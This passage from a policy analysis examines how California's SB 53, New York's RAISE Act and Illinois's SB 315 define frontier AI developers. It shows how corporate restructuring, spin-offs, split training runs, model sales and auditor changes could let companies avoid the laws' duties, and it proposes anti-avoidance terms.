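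The contract can also let a third party, such as a university or public agency, enforce it. It could require the auditor to publish a short statement every three months confirming that the auditor still has the promised access. If a statement didn't appear, customers and compute suppliers with their own audit conditions could act without waiting for the auditor to accuse its client.

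## Statutory terms that would bind the continuing developer

An audit contract binds only the companies that sign it, but a statute can bind others if it uses a functional definition, which covers organisations based on what they do. For example, a law that applies to anyone who trains a model above a certain size still applies to a developer that changes its name. If the developer moves the training to a subsidiary, the law applies to the subsidiary too, even though the subsidiary never promised anything.

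California, New York and Illinois have passed laws of this kind. California's SB 53 has applied since 1 January 2026, and New York's RAISE Act takes effect on 1 January 2027. Illinois's governor signed SB 315 on 6 July 2026. *Illinois Enacts AI Safety Law* (Levi, Ridgway and colleagues, 2026) describes SB 315 as the first state law to require large AI developers to hire an independent auditor every year. Its first duties begin in January 2027, but those on safety frameworks and audits start a year later (Davis Wright Tremaine, *Illinois Enacts Frontier AI Safety Law*, 2026).

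### What the three laws require

New York and Illinois largely copied California's definitions, which appear in AGORA's *California SB 53 September 2025* (2025), a database copy of the statute. A frontier model is a general-purpose model trained with more than 10²⁶ operations, ten times the level at which the EU presumes systemic risk. A frontier developer is a person or company that has trained, or started to train, such a model. It counts as a large frontier developer if it and its affiliates together had revenue above $500 million in the previous calendar year.

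Every frontier developer must report serious safety incidents, publish basic facts about each new model it releases, and avoid misleading statements about catastrophic risk. A large frontier developer must also publish a safety framework, follow it, and regularly send the state a summary of its assessments of the risks from using its models internally. That last duty can apply to a laboratory that does not release its best model, even though the laboratory may have no duties under the EU's AI Act.

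The table compares SB 53 with the final text of the New York State Senate's *Responsible AI Safety and Education (RAISE) Act* and the Illinois General Assembly's *Artificial Intelligence Safety Measures Act*.

| Term | California | New York | Illinois |
|---|---|---|---|
| Compute threshold | More than 10²⁶ operations | Same | Same |
| Revenue threshold for a large developer | More than $500 million in the previous calendar year | Same | Same |
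| Does affiliates' revenue count? | Yes | Yes | Yes |
| Who is responsible after a model is transferred? | No express rule | No express rule, but a transfer triggers a new disclosure statement | Same as New York |
| Must a large developer follow its own framework? | Yes | Yes | Yes, from 2028 |
| How may it change the framework? | It publishes the new version and a justification within 30 days of a material change | Same | Same |
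| Independent audit | None | None | Every year, from 2028 |
| Maximum penalty | $1 million per violation | $1 million for the first violation, $3 million for each later one | Same as New York |

The state can penalise a large developer for breaking its framework, but these laws let the developer decide most of what the framework contains. According to an analysis of SB 53 for the California State Assembly, the bill sets no particular standards and "simply requires developers to explain whether and how" they manage catastrophic risks. A developer can therefore still openly amend a promise it dislikes.

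A new company in the same group would also need a framework, but moving development to that company might let the group avoid explaining a change. Suppose the old company promises in its framework to delay any model that fails a biological weapons test. If it deletes that promise, it has 30 days to publish its reasons. If a new subsidiary takes over the training and publishes a framework without the promise, the subsidiary can say that this is its first framework, so it hasn't modified anything.

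Past violations may not carry over either. In New York and Illinois the maximum penalty triples after a first violation, and a new company could argue that it has never committed one. That would save it at most $2 million each time, which wouldn't pay for a reorganisation. Still, the texts give no regulator a power like the trucking regulator's to merge a new company's record with the old one's.

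A functional definition also carries over only the duties in the statute. If a developer had promised to give outside evaluators the same access as its employees, the new company wouldn't owe that access unless its own framework included it.

### A $600 million group split in two

A group with revenue of $600 million might consist of two companies, Sales and Lab. Sales earns $350 million from subscriptions. Lab trains a model with 2 × 10²⁶ operations and earns $250 million by licensing it. Neither reaches $500 million alone, so if the law treated each company separately, the group could avoid the main duties by splitting its business this way.

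Counting affiliates' revenue prevents this, and two companies are affiliates even if one controls the other only through intermediaries. As long as Sales owns Lab, Lab's combined revenue is $600 million, so Lab is a large frontier developer. Sales isn't one, because it hasn't trained anything.

| Who controls Lab | Revenue that counts for Lab | Is Lab a large frontier developer? |
|---|---|---|
| Sales | $600 million | Yes |
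| A founder who also controls Sales | $600 million | Yes |
| Nobody, after a spin-off to thousands of shareholders | $250 million | No |
| An unrelated buyer with revenue of $100 million | $350 million | No |
| An unrelated buyer with revenue of $300 million | $550 million | Yes |

After the spin-off, Lab has the same staff, computers and model as before, and at first it has the same shareholders as Sales, but it no longer has to keep a framework. None of the three laws keeps a company in the large category for a while after it leaves a group.

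The laws also don't define control. Owning most of a company's shares would surely count, but it's unclear whether a 30% stake with two board seats would. Steptoe's *California Is Instituting New Compliance Obligations Under the First AI Safety Act* reads affiliates as "potentially including major investors". If a technology giant counted as an affiliate of a small laboratory it had invested in, the giant's revenue alone would put the laboratory over the threshold.

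Timing is another problem. If Lab leaves the group in July 2027, the relevant year is 2026, when the group earned $600 million. The state could argue that Lab and its affiliates passed the threshold that year, and Lab could reply that Sales is no longer its affiliate. The texts don't specify whether affiliation is judged on the day of the test or during the year the money came in.

A fast-growing developer gets a delay even if it doesn't restructure. One that earned $300 million in 2026 and $2 billion in 2027 wouldn't become a large frontier developer until January 2028. A start-up with billions from investors but no sales could stay outside the category for longer.

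New York's original bill would have dealt better with that start-up because it measured spending instead of revenue. MultiState's *New York Finalizes AI Safety Law After Last-Minute Negotiations (RAISE Act)* gives the threshold as $100 million in computing costs for training, on top of the 10²⁶ operations. Training a frontier model requires heavy spending, even for a company that sells nothing. The final version replaced this test with California's revenue threshold.

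### Splitting the training

The affiliate rule adds up revenue but not computing power. Suppose Lab trains a base model with 8 × 10²⁵ operations, and a sister company, Tuning, gives it further training with 4 × 10²⁵. The total is 1.2 × 10²⁶, so the finished model probably counts as a frontier model, because the definition includes the original training run and later modifications. But SB 53 defines a frontier developer as a person that has itself used, or intends to use, more than 10²⁶ operations on the model. Read literally, that definition covers neither company, because each stayed below the threshold.

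A California court might reject that reading, since SB 53 instructs courts to interpret it liberally to achieve its purposes. The state could also argue that one company planned the whole project and so "initiated" the training. New York and Illinois address the problem better by defining a person to include a joint venture and any "group of persons acting in concert", so Lab and Tuning could together be one developer.

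Better training methods could have a similar effect without any new company, because a developer may eventually match today's frontier models with fewer than 10²⁶ operations. From January 2027, California's technology department must recommend updates to the definitions each year, though the legislature would have to pass any changes. The department must consider whether outsiders could verify that a developer is covered. Such verification would help identify which company in a group has the duties.

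### Selling a finished model

All three laws define a frontier developer by whether it trains a frontier model, so the main duties may not apply to a company that buys a finished model and offers it to the public, however large the company is.

Suppose Lab sells every right in its frontier model to Retailer, a company with revenue of $2 billion that has never trained a model. In California, Lab remains a frontier developer because it "has trained" a frontier model. But its framework has to cover only its own frontier models, and Lab can say this one now belongs to Retailer. Illinois uses the present tense, referring to a person who "trains" a frontier model, so Lab might argue there that it stopped being a frontier developer when it stopped training.

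Retailer would probably adapt the model before selling access to it. If the adaptation took 10²⁴ operations, the state could point out that the model's total still exceeds 10²⁶. Retailer could answer that it had itself used only a hundredth of that amount. SB 53's two definitions support different answers, and the outcome would depend on which one a court treated as decisive.

New York and Illinois try to keep track of sales. A large frontier developer can't develop, deploy or operate a frontier model in either state without filing a disclosure statement that lists every name it does business under, and it must renew the statement whenever ownership of the model changes. If the developer or its ultimate parent is privately held, the statement also names anyone with a stake of 5% or more and anyone who held such a stake in the owner or its predecessors during the previous five years. Those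 details would help officials connect a new company with an old one.

A listed parent has to reveal much less, because the owner then names only holders of at least 50% of the developer, which may mean just the parent.

Retailer may not have to file anything, because the duty belongs to large frontier developers. But the penalty clause applies to "any person" who deploys or operates a "large frontier model" without a current statement, and neither law defines "large frontier model". The penalty is $1,000 a day, or $365,000 a year, plus any unpaid fees. Even if Retailer filed, the statement would identify it without committing it to any safeguards.

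### The clauses that didn't survive

The earlier text from the New York State Senate covered this situation. If a person transferred full intellectual property rights in a frontier model and kept none of them, the recipient became "the large developer" and took on all the duties. Retailer would therefore have been responsible from the day of the sale. If Lab had kept some of the rights, the clause wouldn't have applied and Lab would have remained responsible.

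The bill sent to Governor Kathy Hochul still contained the clause. Baker McKenzie's *The Big Apple Sends Responsible Artificial Intelligence Safety and Education Act* discusses it together with the exemption for universities doing academic research, which comes just before it. The clause's drafters may therefore have been thinking mainly of universities. Without the clause, a university could train a model under the exemption and sell it to a company that had never trained one. The final Act keeps the exemption but omits the clause.

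Hochul signed the original bill in December 2025 on the understanding that the legislature would amend it. In her memorandum, she complained of "broad compliance obligations on large-scale models without adequate specificity", according to Davis Wright Tremaine's *NY Overhauls Transparency and Governance Requirements for Frontier AI Developers* (2026). The legislature then repealed the whole article and replaced it with one based on California's law. Hochul's published complaint didn't single out the transfer clause, so the legislature probably dropped it because California's law had no equivalent.

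The final Act also omits a useful provision on models that "an unaffiliated third party" has modified. Davis Wright Tremaine's *New York Enacts RAISE Act for AI Transparency Amid Federal Preemption Debate* (2025) quotes it from Hochul's memorandum. When reporting an incident with such a model, the original developer could have explained that its knowledge was limited. Because the provision covered only unaffiliated third parties, a developer could not have pleaded ignorance about what its own sister company had done.

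California's SB 1047 had the most explicit anti-avoidance rule, meaning a rule that disregards a structure whose purpose or effect is to escape a duty. It would have required courts to disregard corporate formalities and hold affiliates jointly liable if the affiliates had purposely and unreasonably structured themselves to limit or avoid liability, and the structure impeded recovering penalties or damages or obtaining a court order.

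Governor Gavin Newsom vetoed SB 1047 in September 2024. He objected that it regulated the largest models regardless of how they were used, and didn't mention the rule on affiliates. SB 53, which he signed a year later, has no such rule, but it also needs one less because its penalties are smaller. SB 1047 allowed penalties of up to 10% of the cost of the computing power used in training for a first violation that caused serious harm, so a developer whose model cost $500 million to train could have owed $50 million. Avoiding a penalty that large might have been worth the trouble of putting the model in a company with no money, but avoiding SB 53's maximum of $1 million hardly is.

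SB 1047's rule was also narrow, because it would have made affiliates pay after a violation but not required them to test models or admit auditors beforehand. Another part of the bill might have done more to expose relabelling. According to an analysis for the California State Assembly, it would have required operators of large computer clusters to identify their customers and be able to shut down training. A new company that hides its link to a predecessor still has to rent or own computers. None of the three enacted laws includes the requirement for cluster operators.

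### Auditors, and developers that change them

Illinois requires a large frontier developer to hire an independent auditor from 1 January 2028, or 90 days after it first qualifies as large, whichever is later. A company created in a reorganisation could presumably get its own 90 days. If it took over a group's training on 1 January 2029, it could wait until 1 April. This would only delay the requirement, but a group that reorganised every year could repeat the delay.

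The auditor must have access to everything reasonably necessary, including unredacted documents. It reports whether the developer has substantially complied with the law's requirements on frameworks and transparency, and assesses the developer's internal controls. The developer then has 30 days to publish a summary and a redacted copy of the report.

Neither the auditor nor its client may have a financial interest in the other, and the fee can't depend on the result. The first rule would exclude an auditor that owned shares in its client. It might still allow Accenture's joint business group with Anthropic, because that isn't necessarily an interest "in the other party".

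An Illinois developer can hire a different auditor every year without explaining why. Under American securities law, by contrast, a listed company that changes its accountant must announce the change within four business days and disclose any recent disagreements with the accountant. The departing accountant then writes a letter saying whether it agrees with the company's statement. A similar rule for AI would stop a developer from quietly replacing an auditor that had asked about a new subsidiary.

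An earlier version of SB 53 also required annual independent audits, as summarised in LegiPlex's *California 2025-2026 Regular Session*, but the enacted law only requires developers to describe how they use outside assessors. SB 813, another Californian bill from 2025, would as introduced have let the state approve private organisations to certify AI models. Each organisation would have had to specify how long its certificates lasted, which updates required a new one, and how it would deal with a developer that stopped complying. Certification was voluntary, so a developer that left would have lost its certificate and the legal protection that came with it, but could have kept operating. It might also have looked for a less strict certifier.

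AB 1405 would have required auditors to enrol with a state agency and given the public a way to report misconduct. That might have discouraged an auditor from helping a client hide a restructuring. But the bill's duties fell mainly on auditors, so it would have done little about a developer that dismissed its auditor.

### Federal law and pre-emption

As of December 2026, no federal statute requires safety frameworks or audits. In September 2025, Senators Josh Hawley and Richard Blumenthal proposed the Artificial Intelligence Risk Evaluation Act, which would require developers of the most advanced systems to take part in a Department of Energy testing programme before deployment. It hasn't become law.

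Congress could also pre-empt, or override, the state laws with a federal one. In July 2025 the Senate voted 99 to 1 to remove a moratorium on state AI regulation from a budget bill. That December, Trump ordered the Justice Department to set up a task force to challenge state AI laws in court. An executive order can't repeal a state law by itself, so these laws bind developers unless Congress overrides them or a court strikes them down.

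California's SB 53 does not apply where federal law pre-empts it or where it strictly conflicts with a contract between a developer and a federal agency. California can also let developers meet its incident-reporting rules by following an equivalent federal standard. Illinois treats a developer that follows an approved federal standard as complying with its whole Act, but the state may approve only a standard that requires equivalent independent audits.

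How a federal law defined developers would matter as much as how strict it was. If Congress overrode state laws and applied its own rules only to a list of named companies, or to the signatories of the White House accord, a developer could again benefit from moving its work to a company outside that group.

### Intent or effect

An anti-avoidance rule can depend on why a company reorganised or on what the reorganisation did. SB 1047 required proof of both. New York's transfer clause, since dropped, and the affiliate revenue rule depend only on effect, so no one has to prove why the company reorganised.

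In principle, an intent test does not penalize honest deals. If Lab's owners sell it because they need the money, they are not liable, even though Lab's duties shrink. But they can't be sure of that when they sign, because a prosecutor might later read an ordinary email about "regulatory burden" as proof of evasion. Good lawyers can also easily plan around the test.

A rule based on effect is more predictable, but it also covers genuine sales and spin-offs and can burden small buyers. Suppose a company with revenue of $20 million wants to buy an old frontier model from a bankrupt developer to run a translation service. Under the clause New York dropped, the purchase would have made it a large developer, with the same duties as a company a thousand times its size. It might therefore decide not to buy, leaving the bankrupt developer's creditors with less money.

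How much an effect test burdens honest companies depends on what the rule requires. If four of 20 reorganisations in a decade were designed to escape a duty, and a state could prove intent half the time, an intent test would catch two of the four and none of the 16 honest ones, while an effect test would catch all 20. If each company had to publish a comparison of its old and new frameworks for $200,000, the 16 honest ones would spend $3.2 million in total, which is tiny next to the cost of training a frontier model. But if the rule made former affiliates liable for each other's penalties for years, it could stop some of the 16 honest deals.

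Legislators could therefore use effect for duties that mostly involve information, and keep intent for heavy liability. Added to the existing state laws, the terms might look like this:

1. Affiliates' computing power counts together, as their revenue already does.
2. A company that acquires a frontier model and deploys it takes on a frontier developer's duties for that model. It needs a full framework only if it passes the revenue threshold.
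3. A company that takes over another's frontier training must follow the old framework until it publishes its own, and must justify every material difference.
4. A company that leaves a group remains a large frontier developer for two years.
5. Past violations and audit reports pass to the company that takes over the work.
6. A court may make affiliates jointly liable if they arranged their structure to avoid penalties.

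The translation company would have to publish basic facts about its model and report incidents, but wouldn't need a full framework. Lab would have to keep its framework for two years after the spin-off, whatever its owners' reasons for separating. That is a real burden on an honest spin-off, though Lab would already have the documents and the staff who wrote them.

These terms would still only partly cover a licence-and-hire deal. If Microsoft had made such a deal under them and deployed the start-up's model, the second term would have applied. If it had instead hired the researchers and trained a new model using more than 10²⁶ operations, it would have been a large frontier developer anyway. But it could have followed its own framework without explaining how that differed from the start-up's, unless a court decided that hiring most of a company's researchers amounted to taking over its training.
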